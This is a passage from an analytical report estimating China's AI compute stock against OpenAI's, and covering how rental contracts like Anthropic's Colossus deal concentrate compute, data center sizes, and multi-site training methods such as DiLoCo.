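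About half of the legally imported compute comes from the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 0.22 million H100e. The H20 has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but draws more than half as much power, which helps explain why China's share of the world's AI compute is larger in gigawatts than in H100e. The H20 also has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

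Card counts are even less informative than gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* cites the research firm IDC's figure of 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia. ChinaTalk counts only 1.9 million legal Nvidia chips across all years, so IDC probably includes weaker models.

Huawei made about 0.70 million of the 0.90 million H100e of domestic chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, made 0.07 million, and Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several smaller firms made the rest.

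The smuggling estimates are based on court cases and press reports, plus a guess at how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases adds up to almost 300,000 H100e, and Epoch AI assumes that somewhere between 10 and 80 percent of the trade was detected. One case, in which American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

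Even less is known about rented chips. ChinaTalk adds up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and scales up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses with Oracle. American cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e.

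A second ChinaTalk estimate, published under the same title by Nick Corvino, starts from the work that Chinese chips do. Corvino puts the requirement at no less than 558,000 H100e: 431,000 to serve users and 128,000 for training. Assuming 20 percent utilization across the whole fleet, the total is 2.8 million H100e, the same as ChinaTalk's count of chips. The agreement is weak evidence, because the 20 percent comes from conversations and other people's guesses, and at 30 percent the total would be 1.9 million.

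China's official statistics suggest a total between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that put China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 at 1,590 exaFLOP per second (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). That equals 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations and 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports another count, based on customs records and domestic production, in which about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 2 million.

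Adding ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports and domestic chips to Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips also gives 2.0 million H100e, which is probably the best single figure for the chips inside China. American companies owned at least 15.6 million of the H100e sold by then. The ratio of American to Chinese compute was therefore about 14 by Epoch AI's ownership count, 8 counting all chips inside China, and between 5 and 6 with rented chips included. The AI Futures Project's assumption of a fivefold American advantage is close to the ratio that includes rented chips.

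### Who has the chips

No public data give each company's share of this stock in H100e. The nearest substitute is a survey of more than 1,000 data centers by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). It found that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's data center capacity, nearly all of it rented, and that the state-owned telecom carriers own a third.

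Those are shares of buildings, most of which are used for ordinary computing. The survey covers more than 24 gigawatts, while China's 2.0 million H100e would need only about 4 gigawatts even if all the chips used as much power per H100e as Huawei's. A carrier may also not own the chips in its buildings. If ByteDance nevertheless had a fifth of the AI chips in China, it would have about 0.4 million H100e there, plus whatever it rents in Johor and elsewhere. That share would be nearly double OpenAI's share of American-owned chips, which was about 11 percent when counting chips not yet installed, as the Chinese total does. OpenAI would still have had four times as much compute as ByteDance had in China. ByteDance also needs many of its chips for its video apps, which leaves fewer for its AI laboratory.

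ByteDance raised its 2026 capital spending by at least 25 percent (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*) and gave domestic chips a larger share of the budget. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, more than double what they spent a year earlier. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites Reuters reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the stockpile equals almost a third of the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025.

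The independent laboratories have much less. DeepSeek disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a run that 10,000 of those chips could finish in 12 days. Z.ai and Moonshot AI depend partly on foreign data centers. According to *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), Moonshot warned that losing access to those data centers could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

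Corvino roughly estimates that China spreads about 300 million H100e-hours of training compute a year across five large companies, ten medium-sized laboratories, five state or military-linked organizations and some specialized uses such as video models. OpenAI may have used between 90 and 400 million H100e-hours on GPT-4.5 alone, based on Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run. Corvino's total for China may be too low, because it is scaled up from DeepSeek's training run, which used unusually little compute.

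Local governments also build computing centers, generally small ones. Deng (2026) reports in *China, long seen as the world’s factory* that the city of Beijing aimed to add 50,000 petaFLOP per second in the second half of 2026. That is between 25,000 and 50,000 H100e, depending on the number format.

China's largest sites are small by American standards. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found only two other Chinese sites likely to equal or slightly exceed the 81,000 H100e at Huawei's Horinger campus. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's compute. A Chinese project would need more than 20 sites the size of Horinger to match OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

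Everlyn and colleagues confirm reports of high vacancy in Chinese data centers, but they also describe a shortage of AI capacity. Operators built many of the older facilities for large numbers of small customers, and their empty halls contain no AI chips to pool. Some chips sit unused between training runs, overnight or while awaiting installation. If China needs 558,000 H100e for its current work and has 2.0 million, most of its chips are idle at any given moment, but nobody has measured this directly.

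### The test at the end of 2025

If installation takes three months, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were 10.9 percent (range 7.8 to 13.7 percent) of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Measured in H100e, China had only about half as much compute as OpenAI, according to the ownership data used in Europe 2031. Europe 2031 gives China an 11.5 percent share, but that share is measured in gigawatts and can't be compared directly with OpenAI's share in H100e.

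Comparing the chips directly also doesn't require knowing how many were running worldwide. The table shows how much of its chip stock China would have had to pool.

| Chips counted as Chinese | Total (H100e) | To match OpenAI's median | Across OpenAI's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.1 million | 158% | 114–199% |
| All chips inside China | 2.0 million | 87% | 63–109% |
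| All chips inside China and rented abroad (ChinaTalk's total) | 2.8 million | 62% | 45–78% |

On the narrowest count, China's total compute would not have matched OpenAI's, even if OpenAI's was at the bottom of its estimated range. Pooling all of it would have produced a project about the size of Anthropic or Meta's lab. On the widest count, China's total would have comfortably exceeded OpenAI's, and even the low end of ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 million H100e, would have been just enough to match it.

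It is uncertain whether the chips inside China could together match the largest single project, because the total depends on how many chips were smuggled in. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, the total is 1.66 million H100e, which is too few. At the high end, it is almost 3 million, and China would need to pool less than 60 percent of it to match the project.

Two other corrections could also erase the narrow lead that the chips inside China have over OpenAI's. First, OpenAI's figure covers only running chips, while China's includes some that had not been installed. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei's chips take four months to go from sale to operation. If 13 percent of the chips inside China were not yet running, the lead would disappear. Second, it would disappear if domestic chips did about 30 percent less work than their rated speed implies, relative to OpenAI's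 Nvidia chips. OpenAI may also be the wrong company to compare with China, since the top of the range for Google DeepMind is 2.55 million H100e, more than the median estimate for all the chips inside China.

### The same test in 2026

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold again in 2026, to about 7 million H100e by the end of the year. On current trends, that would be about 13 percent of the world's running compute.

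China probably already had less AI compute than OpenAI by the middle of the year. China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing power at 2,185 exaFLOP per second at the end of June, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). That is at most 2.2 million H100e. With another million rented abroad, China would have had 3.2 million, compared with about 3.5 million for OpenAI if OpenAI's growth was steady.

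For the end of 2026, a generous count for China would run as follows:

- 2.0 million H100e inside China at the start of the year
- 0.9 million from Huawei's 2026 production
- 0.25 million from other Chinese makers, if they keep their size relative to Huawei
- 0.5 million of smuggled chips, as in 2025
- 0.6 million from the Hong Kong stockpile, if Beijing lets it in
- 1.0 million rented abroad

China's total is about 5.2 million, or three-quarters of what OpenAI would have. China would match OpenAI only if it pooled all its compute and OpenAI's had tripled instead of quadrupling. Without the stockpile and the rented chips, China's total is about 3.6 million, or half of OpenAI's.

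The rented million is now the least secure item on the list. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that it would grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving parts of their 2027 budgets to domestic alternatives. Those alternatives are unlikely to make up the difference soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total compute produced.

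### Why no project could use the whole stock

Much of China's compute already does work that a government would be reluctant to stop. Short-video and shopping apps such as Douyin and Taobao rank posts and products with little drop in demand at night. Corvino assigns only 30,000 H100e to all such recommendation systems, which looks low because Meta alone used about 0.8 million outside its AI laboratory. Corvino suggests that Chinese companies may do more of this work on weaker specialized processors, but the real figure could also be several times higher.

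Corvino estimates that Chinese businesses keep about 50,000 H100e busy through paid cloud access to AI models, and that surveillance, military-related and industrial systems use another 45,000. These figures assume chips run around the clock, so more chips must be installed to handle busy periods. A state project could take over some of this capacity, but companies that had built AI into their operations would lose the service.

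Smuggled chips are hard to gather for different reasons. Journalists found dealers in China who sold 200 or 300 at a time, and others who sold a few dozen a month. The owners have reason to keep quiet about purchases that broke American law, and Nvidia does not service large clusters of smuggled chips. But two alleged schemes, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, so much of the smuggled stock may be in larger clusters.

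Chips rented abroad are outside China's jurisdiction. Beijing could tell ByteDance how to use the cluster it rents in Johor, but the United States could cut off access to it. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too pessimistic. A training run within one foreign data center hardly depends on its distance from China, and Chinese developers have been renting chips abroad to train advanced models. Distance and the differences between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips matter more when a single run is spread across several sites, though those sites could still run separate experiments or serve customers.

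If China reserved the 431,000 H100e that Corvino estimates its existing services need, and could not access half of the smuggled chips, it could pool roughly 1.25 million of the 2.0 million H100e inside the country. That is about 60 percent of the stock and 70 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. By the end of 2026, the same share of a 3.6 million stock would be less than a third of OpenAI's expected total. Even so, a pool of 1.25 million would have been about three times as large as ByteDance's share, which was a fifth of the chips inside China.

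## How rental contracts gather compute without government action

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so either can become a much larger project by signing contracts, without a merger or a government order. Many of these contracts pay for data centers that don't exist yet, and the chips take a year or more to arrive. Others transfer chips that are already running from one user to another within weeks.

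### How a laboratory secures chips it does not own

Anyone can rent a few AI chips by the hour, but no cloud provider keeps hundreds of thousands idle, so a laboratory that needs that many reserves them for a fixed period. In the largest contracts, the laboratory promises to spend a minimum amount over several years. Anthropic has such agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and pays whether or not it uses the compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can leave the three cloud agreements if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

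These promises are risky for Anthropic because its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). But the promises give the supplier a predictable income to borrow against, so the supplier can pay for a site designed around one tenant, such as the Project Rainier campus that Amazon built for Anthropic.

Cloud and chip companies also invest in the laboratories that buy from them. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon invested $5 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Much of this money returns to the investors as rent, but it lets the laboratory pay for compute before revenue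 from customers can cover it.

Some suppliers guarantee debts instead of providing cash. According to Epoch AI, Google and Broadcom agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or the data center company Fluidstack stopped paying its debts. Lenders then charge less because both guarantors have longer records and steadier income than Anthropic.

### Colossus: one competitor's compute becomes another's

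In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor SpaceX. It also rented part of Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay a reduced fee in May and June, while the capacity came into use, and then $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 partly because it had trouble using it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that communication delays and mismatched chips had hampered SpaceX's attempts to connect the site to its other data centers. Anthropic had less need to connect the site to others because it has spent years on software that assigns each job to a suitable type of chip at one of several cloud providers. It could therefore use Colossus 1 as one more separate site.

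The rental added no chips to the American total, but it greatly changed the relative size of the two projects. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceX's laboratory. Moving 300,000 H100e from SpaceX to Anthropic would have raised that ratio to 4.7 if nothing else had changed. SpaceX was also adding chips at Colossus 2, which reduced the effect.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the deal had grown by October, when Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity in December. If Anthropic pays the same rate Google agreed to pay SpaceX, about $4.50 per H100e per hour, that monthly payment rents roughly 0.9 million H100e, more than three-quarters of all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

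Anthropic paid more to get compute quickly. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *Anthropic, Amended* that about half of the company's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, up from 48 cents a quarter earlier.

Long-term compute is cheaper, judging by OpenAI's 2026 budget of $50 billion. If OpenAI's compute grows steadily to the 7 million H100e that Epoch AI expects by the end of the year, that budget comes to about $1.50 per H100e per hour, a third of what Google pays SpaceX.

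### The main contracts in late 2026

AIStockWire counted $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing in mid-November 2026. OpenAI accounted for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, together 89 percent. The table combines that count with the breakdown of Anthropic's draft prospectus that Parekh (2026) published in *AI*. OpenAI's Amazon figure is Amazon's $248 billion minus Anthropic's part.

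| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | none listed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | about $31 billion |
| Amazon | about $138 billion | about $110 billion |
| Google | signed in 2025, amount not listed | about $111 billion |
| SpaceX | none listed | up to $120.5 billion |
| CoreWeave | $42.4 billion, including the chipmaker Cerebras | signed in April 2026, amount not listed |

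The 89 percent is not a forecast of the two laboratories' share of future compute. Google and Meta need no contract to use their own chips, so the count omits most of what they build for themselves. The sums also include optional amounts and cover many years. OpenAI's contracts equal almost 15 years of spending at its 2026 rate, so they make sense only if the company keeps growing fast.

Much of the capacity is still to come. Amazon aimed to have one gigawatt of new Trainium capacity running for Anthropic in 2026, but the roughly 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs that Google and Broadcom agreed in April to supply will arrive between 2027 and 2031, according to inter.capital. In November 2026, OpenAI signed a six-year agreement with the cloud company TensorWave for 457 megawatts of AMD chips. 每经网's *TensorWave与OpenAI签署六年协议，将提供457兆瓦AMD AI算力基础设施* (2026) reports that the first deliveries are due in the first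 half of 2027 and the last in early 2028.

### How far the leaders' share could rise

Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a simple projection. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

That gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 80. The starting point is reasonable, since the two laboratories used about 18 percent of running compute at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install. The result depends much more on the difference between two uncertain growth rates:

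| Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 72% | more than exists |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 41% | 84% |
| 4-fold | 3.3-fold | 32% | 52% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 29% | 43% |

Using Emberson's estimate that the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year lowers the five-year figure from 84 to 52 percent. OpenAI's growth may also slow. The company internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips improve as they did in 2024 and 2025, its compute would then grow about 3.3-fold a year, and its share of the world total would barely rise. Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI, so it could raise the pair's average growth.

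The cost of quadrupling compute every year for five years makes such growth hard to believe. Epoch AI reports that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so four times the compute costs about three times as much. At that rate, OpenAI's compute spending would have to rise from $50 billion in 2026 to roughly $1.5 trillion in 2029. The industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion in September, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Epoch AI expects the leaders' compute growth to slow once they have absorbed most of the available compute, unless AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

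The projected 80 percent would also be split between two rivals, so OpenAI's own share matters more for a comparison with China. If OpenAI's share of running American compute grows by a third a year from 14 percent at the end of 2025, it will pass 20 percent in early 2027, and a country with a fifth of America's compute could then no longer match OpenAI. With the slower growth in the third row of the table, OpenAI would reach 20 percent in late 2027. Two or three more years of fast growth would be enough to pass this threshold, so the result doesn't depend on the less plausible end of the projection.

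### What limits a laboratory that wants to rent more

Most compute already has a user, often under a multiyear contract. A laboratory can offer to buy that user out, but it has to pay more than the chips are worth to the user, and demand from the leading laboratories has already made chips scarce. Rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

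Anthropic competes with the companies that have the most chips to rent out. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), it warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn about its plans from its orders. All three also own shares in Anthropic and buy its models. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing chips in dedicated data centers under a program called Anthropic Direct. It still depends on Google and Amazon, which are among those helping to finance its infrastructure.

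Financing is a more immediate limit for newer suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Nscale, a young cloud company, had commitments of more than 3,000 times its annual revenue. At the start of November, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in commitments could still be terminated or depended on conditions such as a supplier finding funding or a site. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion by September 2027, so a credit squeeze would mostly reduce compute planned for later years. Oracle is better placed, having announced on November 20 that it had secured all the funding for its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

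Competition law restricts rentals less than it restricts mergers. American companies must notify regulators of large mergers before completing them, but ordinary cloud contracts usually don't require this, which helps explain how Anthropic could start using Colossus so quickly. Regulators can still challenge an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade. A laboratory that leased all of a rival's chips on the condition that the rival stop developing models would be an obvious target. Anthropic's deal looks safer because SpaceX kept chips for its own models and was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

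An owner can also take the chips back. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX under two agreements, whose fixed periods end in January and March 2027. After each period ends, either company can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose the first part of the capacity in early April and the rest by the end of May. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The company told American regulators that it could easily rent the chips to others or use them for its own models.

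For now, SpaceX has good reason to keep its tenants. Renting compute to Anthropic and Google brings in more than half its revenue (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*), and Musk has suggested that renting may pay better than developing new AI. This could change quickly in a takeoff. If chips became far more valuable for research than for rent, owners with their own laboratories would want them back just when the tenants needed them most. Long contracts offer some protection, but a cloud company might choose to pay damages rather than fall behind. Google and Amazon would gain less than SpaceX from taking chips back from Anthropic, because they own shares in Anthropic that would become more valuable if it succeeded.

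### Contracts compared with state pooling

Contracts can quickly pool chips that are already running. Anthropic announced the Colossus deal on May 6 and was due to pay the full fee from July, so the transfer took about two months. A government forcing a similar transfer might first need a law or a court victory, and the owner would have little reason to help.

A laboratory can rent chips only from owners who accept its price. Google could refuse any offer for the TPUs that run its advertising business, but a state with compulsory powers could take them. After years of renting, OpenAI had only 14 percent of running American compute, whereas a Chinese state project might be able to pool around 60 percent of the chips inside China. Renting also leaves the chips divided between at least two strong bidders, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same capacity. But a laboratory can rent chips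 in countries where its own government has no power to seize them.

### Renting by Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories already use the same methods at home. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data center capacity, and Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, took a large stake in the laboratory Moonshot AI in 2024. The small number of chips available limits how much compute they can gather this way. A rental the size of Colossus 1 would take 15 percent of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 and would need nearly four sites like Huawei's Horinger campus. The full SpaceX deal, at roughly 0.9 million H100e, would take almost half of that compute.

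Chinese companies also have less money for such deals. Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter was about half of what Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent on all capital projects in the previous quarter.

Renting abroad gives Chinese laboratories better chips, but the American government can cut off access regardless of the contract's terms. Inside China, the government could help one laboratory rent more without seizing anything, by telling the state-owned telecom carriers to offer that laboratory their AI chips first.

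## Power, networks and mixed chips as limits on a single large run

A contract or a government order can put a million chips under one project's direction, but the chips remain in different buildings and are often of different makes. This is a problem for a large training run, because the chips have to exchange results every few seconds. It matters less for most other AI research, which can run on separate groups of chips that hardly communicate.

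### What a training run needs from its hardware

Developers train a model on one batch of text at a time, updating its parameters, or internal numbers, before starting the next batch. They spread this work over thousands of chips. Chips that share one copy of the model exchange intermediate results many times per batch, so developers keep them close together. Each copy processes a different part of the batch, and all the copies then combine their updates.

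The links between chips need high bandwidth (a lot of data per second) and low latency (a short delay before the data arrives). The chips also have to keep working, because in a standard run every copy waits for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated a run in which each chip fails once a year on average, a deliberately harsh assumption. With 1.2 million chips, the time between failures would be

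1 year / 1.2 million ≈ 26 seconds

The run would spend only 27 percent of its time on useful work. Software that drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest would raise that to 58 percent.

Many runs are far smaller and lose much less. Microsoft trained its MAI-Base-1 model at one site on 8,192 GB200 chips, or about 21,000 H100e, and the run spent 90 percent of its time on useful work, according to Lockwood's *MAI-1*.

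Experiments are much easier to spread out, because each one can have its own group of chips. A site that generates synthetic training data needs only a copy of the model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from how well it did, is also fairly easy to divide. A remote site can produce the attempts, called rollouts, and send back the text and scores. It occasionally needs an updated model, but copying 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes only 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link.

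These kinds of work are a growing part of model development. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as a range of workloads with different requirements, rather than the single job it used to be.

### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI ranks data centers by IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to that figure. The table combines Epoch AI's late November estimates for the five largest sites with its estimates for three Chinese sites, taken from *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) and its page on Horinger.

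| Site | Main users | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 MW | 0.77 million |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | possibly ByteDance | 221 MW | 0.12 million |
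| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei and its customers | 170 MW | 0.08 million |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | probably Alibaba | 169 MW | 0.03 million |

Even a single laboratory's compute doesn't fit on one site. If OpenAI has about 7 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2026, the Abilene site will hold only about 15 percent of them.

Colossus 2 has 12 times as much compute as Ulanqab and now 18 times as much as Horinger. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2, with 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilization, would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 3's training. The same run at Ulanqab would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 3's. Zhangbei has little compute for its power because it uses Nvidia H20s.

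Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site, will reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. It projects that New Carlisle will reach 1,925 megawatts that year, Stargate New Mexico 1,750, and Meta's Hyperion 1,632. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

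Compute per site is growing faster than power because newer chips are more efficient. The record power for a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record compute, in H100e, has doubled every seven. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. That is about as much compute as all the chips likely to be inside China at the end of 2026 if Beijing doesn't release the Hong Kong stockpile. Ulanqab should have 0.39 million H100e by late 2027, and Horinger 0.14 million in early 2028.

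### What slows the building of new sites

Large AI data centers take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Colossus 2 was exceptionally fast. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to the end of February 2025. The first 239 megawatts were running less than eight months later, and 946 megawatts by mid-June 2026. SpaceX had a head start because it expanded from an existing building.

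Musk wrote in December 2026 that Colossus 2's IT power would double to about 2.5 gigawatts within roughly 30 days, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. That is well above the 1.5 gigawatts Epoch AI projected for February 2027.

China's largest AI sites have not gone up as quickly as its reputation for fast construction would suggest. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China can build a hospital in a weekend while American data centers take three years. Ulanqab, however, took 20 months from land clearing to reach 221 megawatts, and Horinger took 34 months to reach 170. A shortage of chips may be part of the reason, since there is little point in finishing a building before there are chips to put in it.

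Electricity is usually the bottleneck in the United States. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem* reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for a single huge customer, because AI demand might fall or the customer might go bankrupt. The largest American transmission lines carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, while China has lines that carry over 10.

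Developers often avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate program will use on-site gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. SpaceX put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get permission to run them sooner. Larger sites that generate their own power may also need a major gas pipeline.

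Local opposition is also growing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. But the map shows only 8 contested, blocked or canceled projects, compared with 96 large sites in operation or under construction. The list of disputes is probably incomplete, but opposition does not seem to have stopped many of the largest projects so far.

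A project can still use chips that are already running, because they already have power. If it leaves them in place, it avoids the queue for a grid connection but has to make separate sites work together.

### How one run can use several sites

The simplest way to divide a run among sites is data parallelism, which repeats the same cycle for every batch:

1. Each site has a complete copy of the model and takes a part of the batch in proportion to its computing power.
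2. Each site calculates how its part of the batch should change the parameters. These proposed changes are the gradient.
3. The sites pass their gradients around a network and combine them.
4. Every site applies the same combined change, so that the copies stay identical, and starts the next batch.

Epoch AI outlined a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 data centers in the eastern United States. The data centers would sit next to gas power plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, and 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber would connect them in a ring. Together they would have about 3.7 million GB200 chips, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

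The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Larger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites, but beyond a certain size they make training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that size at 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs 1.8 million batches, with 4.8 seconds available for each. For the exchanges to lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, the sites have to finish each one in about a quarter of a second.

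A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The rest of the time goes to sending the data. With links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second and 16 bits per parameter, the total is

0.024 + (72 × 10¹² × 16) / (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.22 seconds

Even if the chips did nothing during the exchanges, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fiber and $120 million is for switches. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1 percent to the construction cost.

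The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller training runs. DeepSeek's V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were also the limit for the larger model, the sites would have only 0.27 seconds to process each batch, and exchanges of 0.22 seconds could nearly double the length of the run. More bandwidth would shorten the exchanges, but not below the 24 milliseconds of signal delay on a network of this length.

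The fiber could also be harder to get than its cost suggests, because it crosses many states and needs permits. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to spread runs over distant sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. A single campus is also a safer investment, because future training methods might need more communication.

Lockwood, in *Multicluster training*, quotes a Microsoft executive who said the company's long-distance AI network supports up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's design needs. If all of that capacity were available between each pair of sites, the sites could exchange the gradient of a model with 5 trillion parameters in about 0.2 seconds plus the signal delay. A project could therefore train a very large model across existing sites before anyone built a petabit network, provided that those sites had such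 connections.

### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets sites train separately for many steps between updates to a shared model. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After a set number of steps, the sites average the changes to their parameters and use the average to update the shared model. Every site then continues from the updated model. If they do this every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much data.

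In the original DiLoCo, the sites exchange the whole model at once, so they still need high bandwidth for short periods. Streaming DiLoCo spreads the load by sending one piece of the model at a time while training continues. But a slow or broken site can still delay the others.

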